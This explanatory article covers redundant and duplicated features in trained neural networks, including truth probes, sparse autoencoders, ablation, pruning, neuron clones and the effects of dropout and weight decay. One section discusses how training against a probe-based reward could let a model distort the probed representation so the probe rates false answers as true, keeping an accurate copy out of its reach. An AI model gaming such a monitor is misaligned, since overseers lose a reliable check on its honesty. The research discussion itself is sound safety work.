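# Redundant and duplicated features in trained neural networks

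## What counts as a second copy of a concept?

Information in a neural network is redundant if it can be recovered from more than one part of the network. For example, dozens of units in a language model, and most of its layers, may carry the information that a sentence is false. Researchers often find redundancy, but they use the word for several situations that have little in common. The differences mostly don't matter for detecting a concept, but they do matter for changing how a network handles it, because a change to one representation may or may not carry over to another.

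A *concept* here is a property of inputs or of the world that a network may represent. The example throughout is whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true. Researchers have studied this concept in language models more closely than most others.

### Neurons, directions and layers

Each unit, or neuron, in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed rule such as the ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and outputs one number, its *activation*. Units are arranged in layers, and a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running sum for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer takes that sum as input and adds its output to it. In Llama-3.1-8B,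 a mid-sized open model, the sum is a list of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers add to it in turn.

A *feature* is a concept as the network represents it, which may be in a single neuron or along a *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of the layer's activations. Researchers have long disputed whether single neurons mean anything. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another, then rotated the axes at random, which leaves every distance between points unchanged. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models, though the best rotation they found still did better than the original axes. So single neurons carry some meaning, but directions carry more.

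When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features. A readout that uses the positive part for f₁ and the negative part for f₂ is wrong only when both features are on, which is rare if each is rare. The best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. Overlap can also cause the opposite error, where a readout meant to detect truth responds to a neighbouring feature.

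Networks get their weights from training. In gradient-based training, a developer defines a loss, such as how badly the model predicts the next token, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) describes this as selection within the existing variation in the model's behaviour.

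### Tools for reading and changing a concept

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a concept. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took the residual stream h at the last token of each statement, subtracted its mean μ over the training statements, and fitted weights w so that

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is the truth direction at that layer, and the probe's output is the *readout*.

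A probe might pick up only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. A classifier that saw only the words was trained on statements about cities and their negations. It scored 0.50, no better than chance, on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer in two sizes of Llama 2. They did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 and 0.55.

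Probes do not change the network. In *ablation*, researchers replace a part's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measure how the network's answers change. In steering, a milder intervention, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations.

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller model that researchers fit to a network's activations, and it has two halves, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write as follows. The encoder turns the activations h into a long list of numbers,

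fᵢ = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)ᵢ,

and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list,

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here W, b and c are weights that the SAE learns. Each entry i is a *latent*: fᵢ is how active it is on this input, and dᵢ is the direction it adds. The usual training objective is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

a reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, with the lengths of the dᵢ held fixed so that the SAE cannot dodge the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and stretching dᵢ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active at a time. The hope is that each latent then matches one concept, and researchers go through the inputs that activate it to decide which.

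### Five things that go by the name of redundancy

The simplest case is two neurons that have the same activation a on every input. If later layers multiply their activations by u₁ and u₂, their total contribution is a(u₁ + u₂). Deleting one neuron and giving the other the combined weight u₁ + u₂ would therefore leave the network's output unchanged.

Units that each carry part of a shared signal can look like copies of one another, but they work differently. Suppose 100 neurons each output +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single neuron then classifies 58% of statements correctly. The average of all 100 gets 98% right, the average of a random 90 gets 97%, and the average of either half gets 92%. Removing ten neurons barely reduces accuracy, even though no neuron is close to being a copy of another.

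In other networks, the spare capacity shows only after damage. When one part is ablated, later parts offset some of the harm, which researchers call *self-repair*. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the ablation then understates how much the missing part mattered. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measuring units one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. It proposes removing the main part first, then checking which other parts now matter more when ablated. This kind of redundancy concerns how the network behaves when damaged, so the backup need not hold a representation of truth in normal operation.

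Two different concepts can also look like one because they usually occur together. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and its conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, computed a direction for each concept by subtracting average activations. In two Qwen models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones), while similarities involving two control concepts stayed between −0.17 and 0.13. Pushing activations along the plausibility direction in some late layers flipped the models' judgements of validity, and pushing them along the validity direction flipped judgements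 of plausibility. The team suspects that the overlap comes from the training text, where valid arguments mostly start from true premises.

Finally, the duplication may exist only in the measuring tool, not in the network. Zhang and Wang call an SAE redundant when different latents have nearly identical decoder directions, and they found more of these near-duplicates among the latents with the largest share of total activity. An SAE can thus learn two latents for truth from a network with a single truth direction. Feature splitting and feature absorption can also divide a concept unevenly among latents, so the number of latents is a poor measure of how many copies the network contains.

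### Three tests for a separable copy

A *copy* is one of several representations that each track the same concept well enough to replace the others. It is a *separable copy* if it can be changed without affecting the other copy or the behaviour that depends on that other copy. Two representations, A and B, must pass three tests to count.

**Each copy alone must predict the concept.** This test is easy to pass, and it can overstate the number of copies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted a truth probe on many kinds of statement, deleted its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated the process. They obtained five directions at right angles to each other that all predicted truth with high accuracy. The best of them scored from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. These are not necessarily five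 copies. A probe's direction need not match the direction along which true and false statements differ, because the best weights also depend on how the noise in different units is correlated. When the two directions differ, deleting the probe's direction leaves part of the same single signal behind, and the next probe can find it.

The choice of statements also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from layers 4 to 10 separated plain true and false statements almost perfectly but got negated ones almost perfectly backwards. Those probes tracked something that matches truth only in statements without "not". A fair test has to include inputs for which truth and features that resemble it give different answers.

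**Two copies of a concept, A and B, must each be movable without moving the other.** If their readouts within one layer are a · h and b · h, adding a vector d to the activations changes them by a · d and b · d, so unless a and b are parallel, some d changes the first and not the second. But that edit may change only the probe's output and not the representation of the concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless something keeps the lengths of both near 1. The edit therefore has to change the representation that the probe reads, and A and B have to be compared after the remaining layers have run, because those layers may make them move together again.

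The table shows three invented networks in which representations A and B predict truth equally well. The last two columns give the share of statements for which reversing one representation changes the other's prediction.

| How the network holds truth | A alone is right | B alone is right | B changes after an edit to A | A changes after an edit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later layer computes B from A | 97% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
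| One direction, which an SAE lists as two latents, A and B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Two separate routes from the input, one to A and one to B | 97% | 96% | 1% | 1% |

Probing unedited activations would not distinguish these networks. Only the last one passes the test. The network in the top row fails even though editing B leaves A unchanged, because information flows forward through the layers and any change to A also changes B.

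**Two representations of a concept count as separate copies only if different behaviour depends on each.** A probe may be able to read a representation that has no effect on behaviour, or none that anyone has found. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the correct answer, ablating the probe's direction never restored it, while ablating the direction for the false answer's token restored it in 11.

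Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting truth and improving answers when they steered a Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction, which predicts truth most widely, narrowed it by 0.07. The effects are small, and factual questions favour directions that came from factual data.

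Most of the familiar kinds of redundancy fail this third test. An experimenter can overwrite one of two identical neurons and leave the other alone, but later layers add the two together, so the same behaviour depends on both. The two halves of the noisy 100 have the same problem. A dormant backup has no behaviour of its own until something breaks. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about a feature on a six-level scale, with prediction and causal use as separate levels. Their scale covers one feature at a time, so it doesn't address whether two representations can diverge.

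### Why a second copy would matter

A developer might reward a model when a probe scores its answers as true, much as Goodfire has used probes, run on a frozen copy of the model, as rewards. The model can earn this reward by giving true answers. Without the frozen copy, it can also earn the reward if training distorts the representation until the probe scores false statements as true.

*Capability entanglement*, where the network's skills depend on the same representation that the reward acts on, may limit the distortion, because distorting that representation would reduce performance. There is some reason to expect this for truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which each statement appears alongside others with the same truth value. The network memorised individual facts within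 a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a line, and its predictions of the text improved. A model like this would predict less well if a reward disrupted that separation. This is a toy model, but the paper also reports a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

If a network had a second, separable copy of the concept, training could distort the copy that the probe reads without harming prediction, because the other copy would still support it. A commenter on Byrnes (2026), *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, suggested that a readout might be robust when the concept behind it is useful for many other things. Steven Byrnes replied that usefulness does not prevent this failure, because the accurate model would still exist where the readout could not detect it. Byrnes supports this with examples from human social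 life, not with measurements on networks.

The reply assumes that the second test is met, meaning that the accurate model can persist apart from what the readout measures. If the useful representation is computed from the one that the reward distorts, as in the top row of the table, the distortion reaches it and the skill suffers. How much protection entanglement gives therefore depends on whether a separable copy already exists and how easily training could build one. The kind of training probably matters too. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes adding a probe's score to the loss, where the gradient runs through the probe and indicates how to defeat it, from adding the score to a reward, where no such gradient exists. According to the same post, it is still unknown how much harder a probe is to defeat in the second setting.

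## How many neurons can a network lose and keep a concept?

The most direct way to look for existing copies of a concept is to delete neurons and check what the network can still do. Researchers have been deleting parts of networks for more than thirty years, mostly to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need. They often find that a large network can lose around half of its units with little effect on its average score. In some networks, the deleted units were copies of the ones that stayed. But a neuron can also be removable because the network never used it, or because the test left out the inputs for which it matters.

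### Pruning, from single weights to attention heads

In 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues published a pruning method called optimal brain damage. It estimates how much setting a given weight to zero would raise the training loss. The estimate is ½hw², where w is the weight and h measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes, so even a large weight can be deleted if the loss hardly depends on it. The developer deletes the weights with the lowest estimates, retrains the network and repeats.

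Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2019) is one explanation of what survives such pruning. Under this hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to suit the task and which could have learned the task alone. A wider network contains more of these candidate subnetworks, or "tickets", so it is more likely to include a winner. The pruned weights would then be mostly losing tickets, not copies of the winning one.

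Pruning research then moved to transformers. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large share of the heads from trained models with little loss in performance, and that some layers worked with a single head. More recently, *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports removing about half the parameters of conventional networks, and about 40% of the prunable units in the language model BERT-base, while scores on several tasks stayed competitive. A pruned network's recovery depends partly on how much further training it gets, so such figures reflect both what the remaining units already encoded and what they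 learned after pruning.

Which neurons a network loses can matter far more than how many. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a model with 72 billion parameters and over 1.1 billion neurons. Masking three of those neurons raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to 20 orders of magnitude.

### Units that a network can drop and units that repeat others

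If most of a wide network consists of losing tickets, it is unclear why they do no harm. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, looked for the answer in two kinds of dispensable unit. A set of units is *prunable* if deleting them barely changes the network's output. A unit is *redundant* if its activation is a linear combination of the activations of other units in the layer. Suppose three units have activations a, b and a + b. Deleting the third and adding its outgoing weights to those of the first two leaves the output unchanged. The third unit may track a different concept from either of the others, so redundancy in this sense is a weaker condition than being a copy.

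The paper proves by construction that the two properties can occur together or separately. The construction starts with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and outgoing weights θ, so its output is θ · u. Each row of the table describes a layer twice as wide that gives exactly the same output.

| Activations | Outgoing weights | Can one delete the second half? | Does the second half repeat the first? |
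|---|---|---|---|
| u and u | θ and 0 | Yes | Yes |
| u and v, with v unrelated to u | θ and 0 | Yes | No |
| u and u | ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), with b large | No | Yes |

In the bottom row, a single unit with θ = 1 and b = 99 is duplicated, and the two copies have outgoing weights of 50 and −49. Together they give the correct output, 50u − 49u = u, but deleting the second makes the output fifty times too large. Although the copies are identical, the network can't lose either one unless someone adjusts the remaining weight. In the middle row, the network can lose units that are not copies. So removability is neither necessary nor sufficient for duplication.

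Something similar to these hand-built cases happens in trained networks. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They measured prunability as the share of units they could delete at random while 80% of test images kept the same label. To measure redundancy, they counted the principal components (the directions along which a layer's activations vary most) needed to explain 95% of the variance, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant. Doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units in all but two comparisons.

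In one family of networks, only the spread of the random starting weights differed. As these networks were made wider, those with small starting weights became more tolerant of losing units, while those with larger ones developed more strongly correlated units, and both stayed accurate. The same increases appeared in networks that had memorised randomly labelled images, so having many dispensable units doesn't show that a network has learned a general concept.

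### Random groups that do the work of a whole layer

Groups of neurons can also be copies of each other, which comparing single neurons would not reveal. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained wide image classifiers, then set all but a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer to zero, without retraining. For each group size, they drew 500 random groups and measured the error on test images.

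They did this for three tasks. One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even and had 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. Another sorted the small photographs of CIFAR10 into ten classes and also had 512 neurons in that layer. The third sorted CIFAR100 photographs into a hundred classes and had 1,024.

Very small groups did badly, and each added neuron helped a lot. Beyond a certain size, the error followed a regular pattern,

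E(w) ≈ E∞ + c/√w,

where w is the number of neurons kept, c is a constant, and E∞ is the error of an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. Making the group four times larger therefore halves the gap to the ensemble. Averages of independent noisy measurements improve at the same rate, as with the hundred noisy truth neurons described earlier.

A random group of neurons from the last layer performed about as well as a complete network with a last layer of that size, as long as the group had more than about 50 neurons for digit parity, 100 for CIFAR10 or 200 for CIFAR100. Doimo and colleagues call such a group a *clone*. Dividing the width of each network's last layer by its threshold gives roughly ten clones for digit parity and five for each of the other tasks.

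Two further measurements support calling these groups clones. One clone on its own still classified almost all the training images correctly. When the team used linear regression to predict the whole layer's activations from those of one clone, the prediction explained nearly all the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated across neurons. With groups below the threshold, the errors were larger and correlated, which means they were missing some information about the images.

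Clones appeared only under certain conditions. In the CIFAR10 network, the full layer reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the clones reached it over the next 20. When the team trained the same network without weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, the square-root pattern never appeared. It did not appear on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, either. Even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer, the network got about 8% of its training images wrong, and a random half of the layer could not reproduce all the important variation in the rest. Large language models do not predict their training text perfectly either, so there is no strong reason to expect them to contain clones of this kind.

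The team estimated that the activations in the last three layers vary along only about 2, 12 and 14 independent dimensions. If 512 neurons are all noisy mixtures of a dozen quantities, any large enough group of those neurons can be used to recover all the quantities. The boundaries between clones are also arbitrary, since the experimenter draws them at random and any neuron could belong to any clone. A clone is therefore more like a sample of one widely spread signal than a second representation with its own place in the network. Like the two halves of the noisy hundred, clones have no behaviour of their own, so they are not separable copies.

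Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked the easier question of whether a random group of neurons holds enough information for a new task. For each of 30 pretrained image models, they trained a linear probe on random neurons from the layer before the output, using a different set of images. In a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons gave accuracy on CIFAR10 within 5% of the full layer's.

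The share of neurons the team could discard depended heavily on the task. While keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy, they could discard 90% of the ResNet50 layer's neurons for CIFAR10 or recognising pet breeds, half for CIFAR100, and only 20% for recognising flower species. The layer's width also mattered. When they trained a version with only eight neurons in that layer, nearly all eight were necessary. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference.

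This ResNet50 is the type of network in which Doimo and colleagues found no clones, but the results are compatible. Nanda and colleagues trained a new readout for each group, and most of their tasks need fewer distinctions than the thousand classes of ImageNet. They also found that once k exceeded about 20% of the layer, k random neurons performed about as well as the k largest principal components, so a random group seems to preserve the layer's dominant variation. A concept that accounts for a lot of that variation will survive the loss of many neurons, while one that depends on a small component may not. In line with this, the lost accuracy was concentrated in a few classes.

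In text models, too, the effect of removing dimensions depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise a passage. Two of the models classified texts almost as well with only eight dimensions, 0.2% of the original number, but removing dimensions affected retrieval (finding the right passage among many) more.

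### Six neurons that handle the word "an"

So far the evidence concerns the last layer of a network, where everything feeds one output. For the inside of a language model, the most detailed case comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of MLP neurons that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction ŷ as

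|h · ∂log p(ŷ)/∂h|,

that is, the neuron's activation h times the rate at which the log-probability of ŷ changes with it. They then linked neurons that repeatedly ranked among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities.

One community consists of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. It makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial".

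They measured such changes with the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities before (p) and after (q) the removal, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if nothing changes. They counted a prediction as disrupted if the divergence was 0.7 or more and preserved if it was 0.2 or less. On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the community of six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Removing the community had little effect on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", presumably because the familiar phrase is enough to predict "example".

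In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept the six neurons, plus four that influence a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. On prompts of this kind, the six neurons can therefore replace nearly everything the MLPs in those layers contribute, although the attention heads and the other 26 layers were left intact.

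To find out what each of the six neurons contributes, the team tested all 64 on/off combinations of them on 100 prompts, keeping the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off. The table gives the most informative results.

| Neurons removed from the community | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
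| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*. Each neuron raises the probability of words that start with a vowel, some more than others, and several different combinations are enough to determine the prediction. The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest and produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it changes little when the other five are present. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six matters.

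The table also suggests that the layer-14 neuron doesn't depend on the other five to detect that the last word was "an", since it still produces most of the effect when they are removed. Presumably it gets this information from the residual stream, which carries the identity of the current word from the start. The six neurons therefore look like partly independent contributors to one behaviour. They are good substitutes for one another, but they are not separable copies because they all serve the same behaviour.

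Other communities are more fragile. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A small community isn't necessarily redundant, so the degree of redundancy has to be measured case by case.

It is also unclear how much of the model works like this. Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. When the team shuffled neurons between communities as a baseline, the shuffled communities explained at least one layer on about 3% of prompts. The method may have missed groups on the remaining prompts, or the computation there may be spread over too many neurons.

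The behaviours it did find are mostly narrow. Of the communities the team classified, 42% complete common phrases and another 20% lower the probability of particular words. Grammar also suits small groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Whether a statement is true is a much broader concept than whether the next word starts with a vowel, so the result for "an" is weak evidence about how a model stores truth.

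### Removable neurons that were never copies

Besides duplication, the simplest reason a network can lose a neuron and keep a concept is that the neuron does nothing. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (*Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2023) recorded activations in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. Deleting them would not have changed the model's output on that text. Voita et al. note that these neurons may be incapable of activating, or may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample.

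More data and the training history can both help to tell these apart. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that units that look dead very early in training sometimes turn back on, but those still idle at 50,000 of a million training steps usually stayed off.

An attention head can be inactive on one input and active on the next. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 language models and chose which heads to switch off separately for each input. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with the other heads in its layer. On average, the team could switch off more than 12% of the heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Because the selection changed with the input, this result doesn't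 show that the same 12% could be deleted permanently. The paper describes earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B that could be removed without effect on Wikipedia text but mattered on text from the code site GitHub.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) give an example of hidden dependence. They attached a learned on-off switch to each of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. This removed 729 heads and improved perplexity on other Wikipedia articles from 10.08 to 9.16, so those heads were redundant by the usual standard.

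But the researchers also tested the model's recall of memorised text by giving it the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The full model did so for 5,540 passages and the pruned one for 473, a drop of 91.5%. Many of the heads that looked dispensable on Wikipedia had been helping with recall. The improvement in perplexity also calls for some caution, because the researchers had tuned the switches on the same kind of text. When they removed 729 heads at random, perplexity rose to 146.82, so the heads were far from interchangeable.

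Image classifiers had shown the same problem years earlier. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks gradually during training and compared 30 networks at each level of pruning with 30 unpruned ones. Removing half the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. That number rose to 637 when 90% of the weights were removed.

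The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were hard. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, and human reviewers said that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the lost accuracy was harmless, since a fifth of these images had wrong or inadequate labels. Still, pruning could similarly make a network lose the ability to tell true from false in unusual or negated statements, while barely changing its average accuracy on a set of plain statements.

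In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) deleted random dimensions from the embeddings of six text models. Across 26 tasks, removing up to half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%. They attribute this to the many dimensions that lower performance, rather than to diffused redundancy. A random cut removes harmful and helpful dimensions together, so the effects partly cancel. They saw similar tolerance when they cut the representations that language models use to predict the next token.

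Removing neurons together helps distinguish these cases. If two neurons are copies, a network can usually lose either one but not both, as with the neurons for "an" in layers 5 and 14. If neither does anything, the network can lose both, and if both do harm, removing them improves it. Joint damage doesn't prove that the neurons are copies, because a confident prediction may survive the loss of one of two unrelated contributions and fail when both are gone. It is therefore also necessary to check whether the two neurons respond alike on both rare and common inputs.

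## Why does training produce duplicates?

Prediction error alone does not favor duplicates. Ten identical units whose outputs add up to s lead to the same predictions, and so the same error, as one unit that outputs s. Whether training ends with one unit or ten depends on the noise that developers add during training, penalties on the weights, how large the weights are at the start, and whether different inputs pass through different weights.

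### Dropout makes spare copies useful

The clearest incentive comes from dropout. At every training step, each unit stays on with probability q, and the software multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/q, which keeps the average total the same. Suppose n identical units share the job of producing s, so that each outputs s/n. Their total is

T = Σ bᵢ · s/(qn),

where bᵢ is 1 if unit i stays on and 0 if it doesn't. The average of T is s, as it should be. But each bᵢ has a variance of q(1 − q), and the units drop out independently, so the variance of T is

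n · (s/(qn))² · q(1 − q) = s²(1 − q)/(qn).

If s is the correct value, this variance is also the expected squared error that dropout adds. With s = 1 and q = 0.5, the added error is 1 for one unit, 0.5 for two and 0.1 for ten. Each extra copy therefore reduces the error, but by less than the one before. The second unit lowers it by 0.5, while the eleventh to twentieth together lower it by only 0.05.

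Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the general version for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. If vᵢ and uᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i, dropout adds

((1 − q)/q) Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

to the squared error. In the best network, the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every unit, so dropout favours spreading the work evenly. This is not quite the same as copying. If the layer has only one quantity to pass on, evenly loaded units are copies of each other. If it has several, each unit can carry a different mixture, and no two units need be alike.

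A mixture can also protect information better than copying. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) compared the layers of a network to a noisy channel. If each layer loses a fraction D of its units and the code has no redundancy, only (1 − D)ᴺ of the information capacity remains after N layers. An error-correcting code spreads each item over many units so that later layers can restore what is missing, which keeps the remaining capacity at 1 − D for any number of layers. With D = 0.1 and ten layers, 90% of the capacity remains with the error-correcting code and 35% without redundancy. When they trained image networks with more dropout, the variance of the activations became concentrated in fewer directions, as expected from a more redundant code.

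It was already unclear in 2018 how far real networks follow this incentive. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued that a network has reason to make only enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. They trained small networks on MNIST digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either correct or random labels, and then removed more and more units. All the networks kept nearly their full training accuracy until the share of units removed reached their training dropout rate. Past that point, the networks that had memorised random labels soon got much worse, which fits the idea that networks make only as many copies as they need. The networks trained on correct labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three rates, so their robustness must have come mostly from something other than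 the amount of dropout.

Studies that count duplicates disagree about whether dropout increases them. *RED* (2021), which compresses networks by merging identical units, could merge considerably more units in an image classifier when its last layer had trained with dropout, although the amount varied a lot between runs. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) also found more redundant neurons at higher dropout rates in a digit classifier. But Nanda and colleagues saw almost no effect in their ResNet50, even at a dropout rate of 0.8.

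RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller, in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, even found a slight effect in the opposite direction. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR10 photographs and grouped first-layer units whose incoming weights had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The table gives the number of groups, so a lower number means more duplicates.

| Units in the layer | No dropout | Dropout 0.2 | Dropout 0.5 | Dropout 0.8 |
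|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 500 | 277 | 272 | 290 | 285 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 365 | 368 | 384 |

Width matters far more than dropout here. Without dropout, about 9% of the units in the narrowest layer were extras beyond one per group, compared with 64% in the widest. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that redundancy depends mainly on network size and activation function. Network type matters too. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found few near-duplicates in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

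The results may be mixed partly because dropout also makes identical units diverge. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) points out that when dropout masks one of two identical units, only the other receives an update on that step, so their weights start to differ. The measures of duplication also differ, and two units can have similar outputs on real images even though their incoming weights are too different to count as duplicates.

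Whether dropout causes duplicates matters mostly for older language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Developers now usually train large models on each text only once, which leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent, and they have largely abandoned it. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of BERT and of Pythia, an open family of language models, with and without dropout. The versions without it predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.

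Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, a method that turns gradients into changes to the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while a method that edits activations worked equally well whether or not the models were trained with dropout. They suggest that dropout had led the models to store several independent copies of each fact, so an edit could miss some of them. This is plausible, but the editing results don't establish that the extra copies existed.

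### Weight decay lets duplicates stay

Most developers still use weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Consider a ReLU unit that contributes a · ReLU(w · x) to the output. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number does not change the output. Among these equivalent versions of the unit, the one with the smallest penalty has ‖w‖ = |a|. Its penalty, ½(‖w‖² + a²), then equals |a|‖w‖, the strength of the unit's contribution.

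The unit can be split into k units without changing its output or its penalty. Unit j has incoming weights √γⱼ · w and an outgoing weight √γⱼ · a, where the shares γⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Each new unit contributes γⱼ · a · ReLU(w · x), so together they give exactly the original output. The penalty of unit j is γⱼ times the original penalty, so the total penalty is also the same. For example, a unit with ‖w‖ = a = 2 has squared weights that sum to 4 + 4 = 8. If it is split into two equal halves, each has ‖w‖ = a = √2 and squared weights that sum to 2 + 2 = 4, for a total of 8.

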